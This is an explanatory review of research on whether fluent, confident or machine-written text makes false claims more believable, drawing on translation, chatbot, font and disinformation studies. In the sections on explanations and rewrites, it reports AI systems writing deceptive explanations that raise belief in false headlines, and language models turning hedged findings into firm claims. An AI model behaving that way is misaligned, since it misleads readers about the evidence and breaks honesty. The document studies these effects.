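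Cox and colleagues showed 272 American adults a product review of an invented heartburn medicine, either without mistakes, with misspellings such as "sevral", or with typos such as "wsa". Overall, the mistakes had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the reviewer, and they made no difference to people who generally distrust others. More trusting people rated the reviewer who made typos 0.78 standard deviations lower than the one who misspelled words, perhaps because typos suggest carelessness. But they rated the reviewer who misspelled words highest, at 0.56, compared with 0.13 for the one who made no mistakes and −0.22 for the one who made typos.

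The only reliable difference was between the two kinds of error, so the result doesn't show that misspellings increase trust. But it does suggest that poor spelling need not make a person seem dishonest. Typos made the reviewer seem less expert, but readers may not think it takes expertise to report from experience that a pill cured heartburn. Cox and colleagues point out that people value customer reviews partly because amateurs write them. A clumsy falsehood could therefore be persuasive if it looks like an honest account from an ordinary person.

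### From ratings to decisions

All these experiments measured ratings or stated intentions, and people may not act on either. The health forum experiments came a little closer to action by defining a trustworthy statement as one the reader "would be prepared to act upon", but nobody had to make a decision about treatment. Sterkens and colleagues asked recruiters how likely they were to interview fictitious applicants. For real decisions, Boland and Queen cite research by Hucks in which loan requests with typos were less likely to succeed. But borrowers who make typos may differ in other ways that matter to lenders, so comparing real loan requests isolates the effect of typos less well than comparing two versions of the same text.

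The health forum results probably also overstate how much mistakes lower trust among readers who know the subject. Witchel and colleagues chose multiple sclerosis because healthy participants would know little about it and would have to rely on other clues. They suggest repeating the experiment with patients, who have more at stake and could judge the advice on its merits. But many people who ask a chatbot a medical question know as little about the answer as those participants did, so the results may apply to them.

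The experiments also didn't test whether excellent prose is more believable than clean prose, because they compared only faulty and clean prose. A hoaxer can avoid most of the penalty for misspellings by using a spell checker, without a language model. The results are good evidence that a clean falsehood is often more believable than a misspelled one, but they don't show that a language model can make a falsehood more believable than a competent human writer could.

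## Why errors in fluent text go unnoticed

Misspellings may lower a reader's trust in a sentence and also prompt the reader to check it. If a website gives a wrong dose as "take two tabelts evry hour", a reader might look at the packet first, but may see no reason to if the same instruction is in clean English. Fluent wording could therefore do harm without making a falsehood more persuasive, because readers may be less likely to check it.

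Clumsy wording protects people in this way only if they notice it and have some means of checking. Machine translation is a good place to study both conditions, because readers who don't know the source language can't check the output against the original themselves.

### Trust after a bad translation

In their 2018 pilot study, Martindale and Carpuat showed people in the United States five passages of machine-translated news. Everyone saw the same three good translations first. The fourth was a good translation, a clumsy one, or a fluent one with the wrong meaning, and the fifth was good. After each passage, participants rated how much they trusted the translation and the system. They then saw a human translation and could revise their ratings.

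Of the 89 people who gave usable responses in the study, 29 saw only good translations, 32 saw the clumsy one and 28 saw the misleading one. The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, though trust recovered after the next good passage. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations.

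Martindale and Carpuat had expected the opposite, since people tend to lose more trust in a machine after they have accepted its wrong answer. All 28 people in the misleading group had taken the wrong meaning from the passage, because the researchers kept only those whose answers to a comprehension question matched the mistranslation. After they read the correct version, their average trust in the machine's translation went from 3.00 to 3.11, a change that could easily be due to chance. They may not have realised that the two versions disagreed, but the survey didn't ask the comprehension question again, so there is no way to tell.

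The study used only one example of each kind of error, and the clumsy passage was very hard to follow. Half of the people who had answered every other comprehension question correctly got the question about that passage wrong. So people may have lost trust because the passage was almost unreadable, and a few grammatical slips might have reduced trust much less. The misleading group was also so small that the true fall in trust could have been as large as about 0.8.

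Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 misleading translations among 43,911 segments from systems in a 2016 contest, or about 1%. They worried that the neural systems then coming into use would produce more, because these systems wrote better English but sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the source.

### Which mistranslations people believe

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, measured how closely belief follows fluency. They had 63 professional translators score machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first saw only the English and scored its fluency and how likely it was to match the original's meaning. They then saw the source text and scored adequacy. A segment counted as fluent, believable or adequate if it scored above average on that measure.

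By this standard, 93.1% of the fluent segments were believable, compared with 10.1% of the others. The same person scored fluency and believability in the same sitting, which may have pulled the two scores together, but the gap is very large. About 22% of the inadequate segments were believable, so readers judging by the English alone would have doubted most of the bad translations in this set but believed the rest.

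Even when text is fluent, a strange meaning can put readers on their guard. The translators rated "we need a human body. we should eat it" as fluent but did not believe it. One talk described film negatives that survived a fire because the reel, called "Sputnik", was elsewhere. One bad translation of the line began "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city", and another read "'putnik' was an interactive film". Both lose the original meaning, but only the second is likely to mislead anyone.

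The dangerous mistranslations are both fluent and plausible. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man without first consulting an Arabic speaker, after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru et al., 2022) describes a test of Google Translate on instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. Most of the translations were acceptable, but an instruction to stop taking a kidney medicine until speaking to a doctor became, in Chinese, an instruction to keep taking it until then. A doctor might reasonably write either instruction, so a patient would have no reason to question the wrong one.

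### The museum experiment

Unlike these two studies, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unnoticed errors lead people to make worse decisions. The participants were 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, who helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages, each in Spanish with an English translation, and rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic. For each message, they then chose which of two photographs matched the Spanish, said how confident they were, and learned whether they had chosen correctly.

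The first and last translations were accurate. The second and third contained errors, and each visitor saw one of three kinds:

- Fluency errors, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree". These did not affect which photograph seemed right.
- Harmless adequacy errors, which changed the meaning but still led to the right photograph.
- Misleading adequacy errors, which led to the wrong photograph.

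The same mistranslation could be harmless or misleading depending on the photographs. One message said there were several small screens, but the translation said "There were several girls in glasses". In the harmless version, the correct photograph showed screens with women in glasses on them. In the misleading version, the correct photograph showed ordinary screens, and the other showed an audience watching a girl in glasses.

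What visitors noticed depended on how much Spanish they knew:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose worse after misleading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row fits the five-step argument well. Most visitors knew some Spanish, and they spotted bad English but not wrong meanings, and the wrong meanings led them to the wrong photographs. Their later attitudes also fit. On a five-point scale, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again at 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. The differences are small, but visitors were no more willing to use the translator again after fluency errors than after errors that had misled them.

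Other results cast doubt on the argument's first step, that readers can judge fluency at a glance. Visitors with no Spanish did not notice even errors like "aol", which English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials. The visitors may have assumed "aol" was a word they didn't know, or felt unable to judge any translation from Spanish. The sample may also have been too small to show an effect, since only about 20 people with no Spanish would have seen the fluency errors.

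The visitors' confidence also suggests that many followed bad translations without trusting them much. People who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, and the kind of error did not significantly affect their confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without good Spanish over-relied on the translations because they couldn't assess them and didn't know what else to do. The task probably encouraged this, because visitors had to pick a photograph and had no other source to consult, but travellers and patients often have to make choices under the same constraints.

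The experiment also can't show that clumsy wording protects anyone. Xiao and colleagues chose fluency errors that would not affect the decision, so nobody saw a translation that was both clumsy and misleading. To test whether bad English would have kept people from choosing the wrong photograph, the researchers would have needed to give some visitors the misleading message about girls in glasses with a few grammatical mistakes added.

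### Wanting to check and being able to

Even a reader who suspects an error may be unable to find it. Visitors who saw misleading errors, and so lost points, were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish. The comparison didn't help people who lacked good Spanish. For them, a warning sign would have been useful only if it had led them to ask someone else or stop relying on the translation.

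Some professionals do avoid translations they can't check. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States, including a surgeon who used Google Translate for Spanish, where she could tell whether the result was right, but avoided it for other languages. A family doctor described using it for rarer languages "out of sheer desperation" when no interpreter was available at six in the morning. Much like the museum visitors, that doctor relied on the translation because there was no alternative.

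According to Deng and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that translating the output back into the reader's own language made people trust the system more but didn't help them identify poor translations.

A second, independent translation seems to work better. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, asked 26 American intelligence analysts with little or no Persian to judge whether Persian news comments were relevant. Some saw output from one neural translation system, and others saw output from two. The second translation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.26. An analyst who would be right 75% of the time with one translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. When two fluent translations disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the disagreement draws attention to errors that neither would reveal alone.

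Adding output from an old rule-based system also helped analysts who had only one neural translation, multiplying their odds by 1.52. That system's English was much clumsier, but each word in it corresponded to something in the Persian, and analysts used it to look up particular words. These gains may be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included comments that the first system had translated badly and another had translated well. Neither addition reliably helped analysts tell whether a comment was favourable or hostile.

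### Wrong answers from ChatGPT

Chatbot users are usually better placed than the museum visitors to spot errors, because they can read the whole text and look up its claims, but they still miss many. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. It found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Nearly all of the code had valid syntax, but much of it contained faulty logic or used software libraries wrongly.

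Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with answers people had written on the forum, without being told which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ones they preferred contained misinformation. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

The programmers missed these errors despite making a real effort to find them. All of them tried out code from at least one answer, and seven searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation. They had the most trouble when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation. When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven said the explanations seemed logical and insightful, and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between expertise in a topic and overlooking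 errors in it.

The 77% figure depends partly on how many of the ChatGPT answers in the comparison were wrong, so it doesn't show that misinformation made an answer more attractive. Overall, the programmers preferred the human answers and rated them as more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 out of 5. As well as being more fluent, ChatGPT's answers were more polite, more formal and usually longer, and length and confident wording may affect trust by themselves. The study had only 56 pairs of ratings, so its percentages are rough.

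GPT-3.5 and its error rate are also long out of date, but the rate at which people overlook errors may have changed less, since it depends partly on their habits. If people miss 39% of wrong answers from a system that is wrong 52% of the time, they miss errors in about 20% of all its answers. If they missed the same share from a system that is wrong 4% of the time, the figure would be about 1.6%. That assumes the remaining errors are no harder to spot, which is doubtful, because improvements in models presumably remove many of the obvious errors first.

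*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent study in which people evaluated several language models' answers over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the material became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. This fits the idea that people fall back on fluency when checking becomes tiring. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring methods between rounds, so it is hard to say what caused the shift, and the evaluators had no clumsy versions of the same answers for comparison.

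### Trick questions in hard-to-read print

A trick question provides a more controlled test of whether ease of reading hides errors: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that in the 1981 study that introduced such questions, people fell for them 52.3% of the time despite knowing the facts. People miss the mistake because Moses and Noah are similar figures; nobody is fooled if the question names Nixon instead.

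In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) put the Moses question to 32 students, some in plain black Arial and others in a grey font that imitates brush strokes. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer. In the clear font, 88% of students answered "two", compared with 53% in the difficult one. In a second experiment, 60 students read a question asking what swallowed Joshua, though the biblical character was Jonah. In the clear font, 47% gave an answer such as "whale", compared with 23% in the difficult one.

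However, the difficult font also led some students to miss an ordinary question. Song and Schwarz asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88% of students correctly answered Switzerland when the question was easy to read, but only 53% did when it was hard to read. The difference in the second experiment was smaller and not significant. Hard print seems to have made students doubt their first answer whether or not it was right. In the first experiment, it reduced wrong answers to the trick question and right answers to the ordinary one by the same amount. Such doubt would do more harm than good to someone reading a mostly accurate source.

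A small replication supports the main result. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered class project at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the first experiment online. Among the 51 people analysed, 92% of those who read the question in the clear font answered "two", compared with 69% of those who read it in the difficult one. The reported p-value is .04, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .08. The effect may well be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

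Larger studies have not supported related claims about difficult fonts. The best-known claim is that people solve more counterintuitive maths problems when the font is hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty makes them think more carefully. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, failed to replicate a similar finding about logic puzzles. The new effect size was −0.03, against 0.64 in the original study, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, a 2025 study of longer texts, difficult fonts made readers less motivated and neither reduced mind-wandering nor improved comprehension.

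Hard-to-read print might help people spot Moses in a question about the ark, which takes only a closer look, but not solve a maths problem, which also takes skill. Still, these failures make it unlikely that difficulty in reading generally makes people more careful. Spelling mistakes could prompt checks for a different reason. A strange font has an innocent explanation, and Song and Schwarz expected its effect to disappear once readers blamed the font for the difficulty. A misspelled dose suggests that the author was careless, which is a better reason to look at the packet. But none of these experiments compared how often people looked up the same false claim with and without misspellings, so it is plausible but unproven that typos lead readers to check.

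## What confident wording, length and explanations add

The programmers who missed errors in ChatGPT's answers said the answers were easy to read and thorough, and gave reasons that seemed logical. Fluency makes an answer easier to read, but not more thorough or logical.

The antibiotics claim can be given a reason without changing its fluency, just as it can be made to sound more or less certain. One version is "Antibiotics shorten colds because they kill the germs that cause them." If this is as fluent as the plain claim but people believe it more, fluency can't be the cause. The reason is also false, so anyone who accepts the whole sentence believes two false things.

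A chatbot's answer is often confident, long and full of reasons as well as fluent. If people trust it more than a hesitant one-line reply, fluency may explain only part of the extra trust, or none of it.

### Reasons to believe a false headline

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much an explanation adds to a bare verdict. In their preregistered online experiment, 1,192 Americans judged either news headlines or trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true") and could revise each rating after reading feedback from an AI system. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3. The feedback was wrong about half the time.

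A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. About 70% of the combined effect therefore came from a three-word verdict, "This is TRUE". That verdict is as grammatical as any explanation, so the extra 0.32 points came from something other than fluency. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

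Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the explanation was logically invalid (an effect of 0.35 points). For example, one false headline announced that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, would hold an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation was that the organisation was launching a bus tour, but even if it were, that wouldn't show that the event was real.

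In a further, unplanned analysis, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how well each deceptive explanation seemed to support its verdict. People tended to believe false headlines more when the explanations scored higher, but not when they were longer or easier to read. This suggests that people responded more to the apparent logic than to the style. However, the experiment used only 28 headlines, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of style. The researchers also measured reading ease with a standard formula based on word and sentence length, which does not account for grammar. With true headlines, explanations that were easier to read seemed to mislead people slightly more, though the evidence was borderline (p = .05).

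A wrong verdict raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, and an explanation added only 0.01. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so need less persuading.

The claim in the paper's title rests on how far people moved their ratings. Deceptive explanations moved ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 points for true headlines. But an honest explanation can't move someone far if they already have the right answer. So the gap may reflect people's starting ratings, and it doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better written or argued.

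### Longer and surer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length and certainty of a language model's explanations separately. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. Some of these gave no reasons and ran to about 9 words, some gave a short explanation of around 24 to 34 words, and others gave a long one of around 64 to 115.

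People were much more confident in an answer when it was worded with certainty. They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long.

Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the data favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

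Longer explanations didn't make the answers more accurate either, because the model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, about as often as the model itself (52%). Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately included questions the model was unsure about.

An explanation can also add errors to a correct answer. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but one of its short explanations said that velocity "is conserved in collisions". Collisions conserve momentum, but generally not velocity. Someone who trusted the answer more because of that explanation would have accepted a false claim about physics along with the correct answer.

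This experiment doesn't fully separate length from content, since the longer explanations usually included more reasons, and the ones worded with uncertainty sometimes included reasons for doubt. But every version was fluent, so differences in fluency are very unlikely to explain the results.

Sounding more certain doesn't always make a text more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading a response from an AI system. The responses were either brief, with one fact and one source, or detailed, with several facts, sources and statistics. Their wording was hedged ("might"), neutral, or emphatic ("without a doubt").

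Detailed responses in neutral wording changed people's beliefs the most. Emphatic wording affected how strongly people held their beliefs, but it was less effective at getting them to change sides. Wu and colleagues noticed that their model left out hedges by default, so the neutral responses were closest to its ordinary style. A chatbot may therefore be able to persuade people just by leaving out hedges, without using emphatic wording.

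The AI system was always correct about the factual claims, and the share of people who took the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. The experiment therefore can't show how well detail and confidence persuade people of falsehoods. The system's useful answers were also detailed and confident, so these features are a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

### When a rewrite drops the "may"

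A language model asked to improve a sentence may also change how certain it sounds. Suppose a research paper says:

"The present data are suggestive of a possible reduction in cold duration with zinc lozenges, pending confirmation in larger trials."

Here are two rewrites:

- Zinc lozenges may shorten colds, but larger trials need to confirm this.
- Researchers have discovered that zinc lozenges shorten colds.

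Both rewrites are more natural than the original. The careful one keeps the original meaning, but the firm one attributes a discovery to the researchers that they did not claim to have made. That attribution is false even if zinc works. If the larger trials find no benefit, the firm rewrite will also be wrong about zinc.

If 60 of 100 findings hedged like this one turned out to be right, the careful rewrites would all be accurate, but the firm ones would all misreport the evidence and 40 of them would also be wrong about the world.

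If readers trusted the firm rewrite more than the original, we couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the better prose and how much from the false certainty. An experimenter could measure the effect of the prose by comparing the original with the careful rewrite, ideally at the same length, and the effect of certainty by comparing the two rewrites.

Models often change the certainty of what they rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased them, rewrote the scientific ones in the style of The New York Times, or simplified the medical ones for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

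The researchers checked this judge against 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Its judgments matched the average human view more closely than a typical person's did (rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). But people agreed only weakly about what sounds certain, so the percentages below are approximate.

Even simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed between 44% and 75%. The same judge found changes in 23.9% of news versions written by people, though those writers may have had other information. The medical rates were lower, between 12.5% and 38.3%.

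Most of the models made sentences firmer about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them more cautious. But GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on the scientific sentences, and Llama 3.3 made medical sentences more cautious more often than it made them firmer. When a scientific sentence started out cautious, four of the five models made it firmer at least half the time. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease without qualification, which might lead a doctor to start treating the disease too soon.

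Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the scientific sentences it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated rewriting could also make the problem worse, as Haiku had made 20% of medical sentences firmer after one paraphrase and 40% after five. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the original meaning and level of certainty, the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific sentences, though no longer mostly by increasing it.

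### Text passed from model to model

Belem and colleagues did not test whether readers believed the rewrites. *Lost Before Translation* tested this with texts that had undergone far more rewriting. Its researchers passed each text through 100 separate calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each time telling the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A final call produced a version for a human reader. Each reader study had about 200 participants. In the study of certainty, each participant read a very cautious text and a very assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either both originals or both final versions.

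| Average rating out of 7 | Cautious text, original | Cautious text, after the chain | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
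| I would share this | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Ratings of credibility, trust and convincingness rose by about 0.5 to 1.2 points. Added certainty and length can't explain all of this, because the chain made assertive texts less assertive and shortened the assertive text from 54 words to 18. The original claim was that it is "an irrefutable fact" that sweeteners lead to weight loss, while the final claim was only that people use them to help manage their weight. Readers had good reason to find the final claim more credible, regardless of how well either was written.

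The originals were also oddly written. The cautious one called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", which no ordinary author would do, so more natural prose may also have contributed to the higher ratings.

The changes in content may also help explain why intentions to use sweeteners did not rise when credibility did. After the chain, the cautious text said that people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. Anyone who believed this would have less reason to use sweeteners, so if belief affects intentions, we would expect intentions to fall, as they did from 2.93 to 2.53 (p = .06). People also became more willing to share both texts, and sharing is one way a falsehood can do harm.

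In another text from the same project, a chain of rewrites created a falsehood. The original was a made-up news article about library renovations, in which a councilman mentioned an earlier parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the version that reached readers, the library renovations themselves faced "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", and the starting date was January 2024, although the original gave only "January".

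### Which results isolate fluency

The misspelling experiments on the health forum isolated one part of fluency by changing each excerpt's spelling while keeping its words and claims the same. None of the studies in this section isolates a part of fluency. Danry and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used fluent text. The first study measured what explanations add, and the other two varied certainty along with length or detail. *Lost Before Translation* changed the prose, certainty, length and content together.

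The effects can be roughly compared as shares of their rating scales. Five misspellings lowered trust on the health forum by 9% to 14% of the scale. A chatbot's wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 18%, and an explanation raised it by another 8%. The studies asked different questions about different texts, so these figures can't show which property matters most. But they suggest that an explanation can matter about as much as clean spelling, and that a chatbot's plain statement that something is true can matter more than either.

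A better test would give readers the same false claim with and without spelling mistakes, and with and without a hedge. Comparing the four versions would show how much correct spelling and confident wording each add to the claim's persuasiveness, and whether confident wording still persuades people when the spelling is bad.

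## Whether readers believe machine-written falsehoods more than human-written ones

Language models write clean prose, so many people expect machine-written falsehoods to be more believable than human-written ones. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 article, argues that fluent wording alone makes AI-generated health claims seem true, even when inaccurate. Researchers have often looked for this effect by comparing the two kinds of falsehood, but such comparisons test the five-step argument only indirectly.

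Suppose someone tweets "doctor gave me antibiotics and my cold was gone in 2 days!!", and a chatbot writes "According to researchers, antibiotics can shorten a cold by about two days." The chatbot's version has better punctuation, but it also mentions researchers and leaves out the personal story. If readers believe it more, the mention of researchers may be the reason. If they believe both equally, the better punctuation may have offset the loss of the personal story.

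### Tweets by GPT-3

The best-known early comparison, by Spitale and colleagues, used 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, 5G and homeopathy for cancer. Twitter users wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the rest, and half of each set were false. On average, participants recognised 92% of the users' false tweets as false, compared with 89% of GPT-3's. They recognised 72% of the users' true tweets as true, compared with 84% of GPT-3's. Participants were therefore more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets whether they were true or false, but the difference was larger for the true ones.

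We can use these averages to calculate readiness to believe (C) and discernment (d′). C was 0.41 for the users' tweets and 0.12 for GPT-3's, so people were less inclined to answer "false" to GPT-3's. Discernment was slightly higher for GPT-3's tweets, at 2.22 compared with 1.99. Repetition has a similar effect in the laboratory, so we would expect this result if GPT-3's tweets were simply easier to take in. People also judged GPT-3's tweets faster, in about 20 seconds instead of 26, and tweet length did not explain the difference.

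Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 informed people better because its text was easier to read and understand. But real tweets may also be hard to judge because they contain jokes or refer to an argument the reader hasn't seen. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, cautions that this result for short texts doesn't show that AI is more persuasive on every health topic or in every setting.

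### News and propaganda

The strongest recent claim that readers believe machine-written falsehoods more comes from NxtGenFake, a Norwegian research project. Jære reports in *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, a 2026 press account, that the researchers asked Americans to rate disinformation without telling them who had written it. The participants found the machine-written texts more credible and informative than the human-written ones, and significantly more of them wanted to keep reading the machine-written texts. Those texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Silje Susanne Alvestad, a linguist on the project.

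This result is hard to weigh because the press account omits the number of participants and the size of the differences, and the researchers don't appear to have published a paper on the test yet. The project also focuses on texts that mix truth with falsehood, so readers may have been responding partly to the true parts.

In *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), the same team, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues, compared 19 human-written propaganda articles with versions that five language models had generated to be more persuasive. The machine versions contained more loaded language, more appeals to fear and more references to authorities, but used a narrower range of techniques overall. These findings are preliminary because only one researcher labelled the texts. If the texts in the reader test were similar, phrases like "according to researchers" could have made them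 seem credible and informative even if their fluency had no effect.

A much larger study found almost no difference. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries. Each person read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine and rated how real they seemed on a four-point scale. Half the items were false, and half were written by GPT-4o. The machine-written items averaged 2.40 and the human-written ones 2.34. Among false items alone, the machine-written ones scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher, roughly half the effect of clear print in the original colour experiment.

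Stefkovics and Gere had predicted that people would find the machine's items less credible, partly because an earlier American experiment had found this for false news about COVID-19. Their survey is a poor test of machine fluency. Local experts translated the items from English into each country's language, so most participants read a human translator's prose even when a machine had written the original. The machine's items also contained added detail and came with AI-generated pictures, either of which could have affected the ratings.

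Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, conclude that it made no significant difference whether people or ChatGPT wrote an article. In 2023, they asked 1,601 people in Spain and the UK to read three short articles each. The articles were about claims that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the British government had changed its citizen registry to match a dictionary's new definitions of "man" and "woman", and that a COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type.

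However, some of the paper's own figures show higher trust in ChatGPT's articles than in human-written ones. In an analysis of clickbait and toxic language, ChatGPT's ordinary articles scored 0.35 points higher for trust, on a scale of seven or eight points (the paper gives both). When articles contained toxic phrases, such as attacks on a particular group, the gap was 0.71 points. These phrases made people trust human-written articles less but had almost no effect on trust in ChatGPT's.

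Song and colleagues describe all the articles as fake news, but many of them rejected the false claim. ChatGPT's largest advantage, 1.33 points, was for articles that rejected a false claim about the COVID-19 vaccine, with headlines such as "The COVID-19 vaccine does not alter blood type". In the paper's model, ChatGPT's advantage was between 0.18 and 0.40 points for articles that supported a false claim.

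| Study | Participants | Machine's advantage when the text was false | Machine's advantage when the text was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | 697 | 3 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Stefkovics and Gere | 27,227 | 0.07 standard deviations | 0.08 standard deviations |
| Song and colleagues | 1,601 | 0.18 to 0.40 points (articles supporting a false claim) | 0.15 to 1.33 points (articles rejecting it) |

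In these three studies, machine writing increased readers' belief in true statements about as much as in false ones, or more. It would therefore probably help people who read mostly accurate text and harm those who read mostly propaganda.

Experiments with real propaganda have found no clear advantage for machine-written text. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, describes an experiment that compared six articles from covert foreign campaigns with GPT-3 articles on the same topics. Americans found the GPT-3 articles nearly as persuasive as the originals. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports on a test in which 880 American adults read articles that a propaganda site had published before or after it began using AI. Readers of the earlier and later articles did not differ significantly in how much they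 agreed with them or how credible they found the site.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also found that people's ratings of machine-written and human-written news largely overlapped. But this is weak evidence, because machines had written about 98% of the texts. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It states that each of its 1,054 participants judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports only 2,318.

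Most of these participants did not know who had written what they read. Telling them might have changed little, since Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people mostly gave the same credibility ratings to texts labelled as AI-written and texts labelled as human-written.

### How well readers still tell true from false

The European participants' ratings depended much more on whether an item was true than on who had written it. They rated real news 2.60 on average and fake news 2.15, a gap about seven times as large as the one between machine-written and human-written items. Even so, they rated 34% of the fake items as mostly or completely real, and only 57% of the real ones.

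In the study by Song and colleagues, discernment varied by topic. Among human-written articles about electric cars, those that rejected the radiation claim scored 1.22 points higher than those that supported it. The gap was 0.56 points for the vaccine claim and 0.13 points for the claim about dictionary definitions.

Readers can also reject bad content when all of it is equally well written. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same format and at the same length, so that style would not affect the comparison. One dialogue was accurate. Another made moderately pseudoscientific claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third made more extreme claims, including that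 electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles realign neural pathways.

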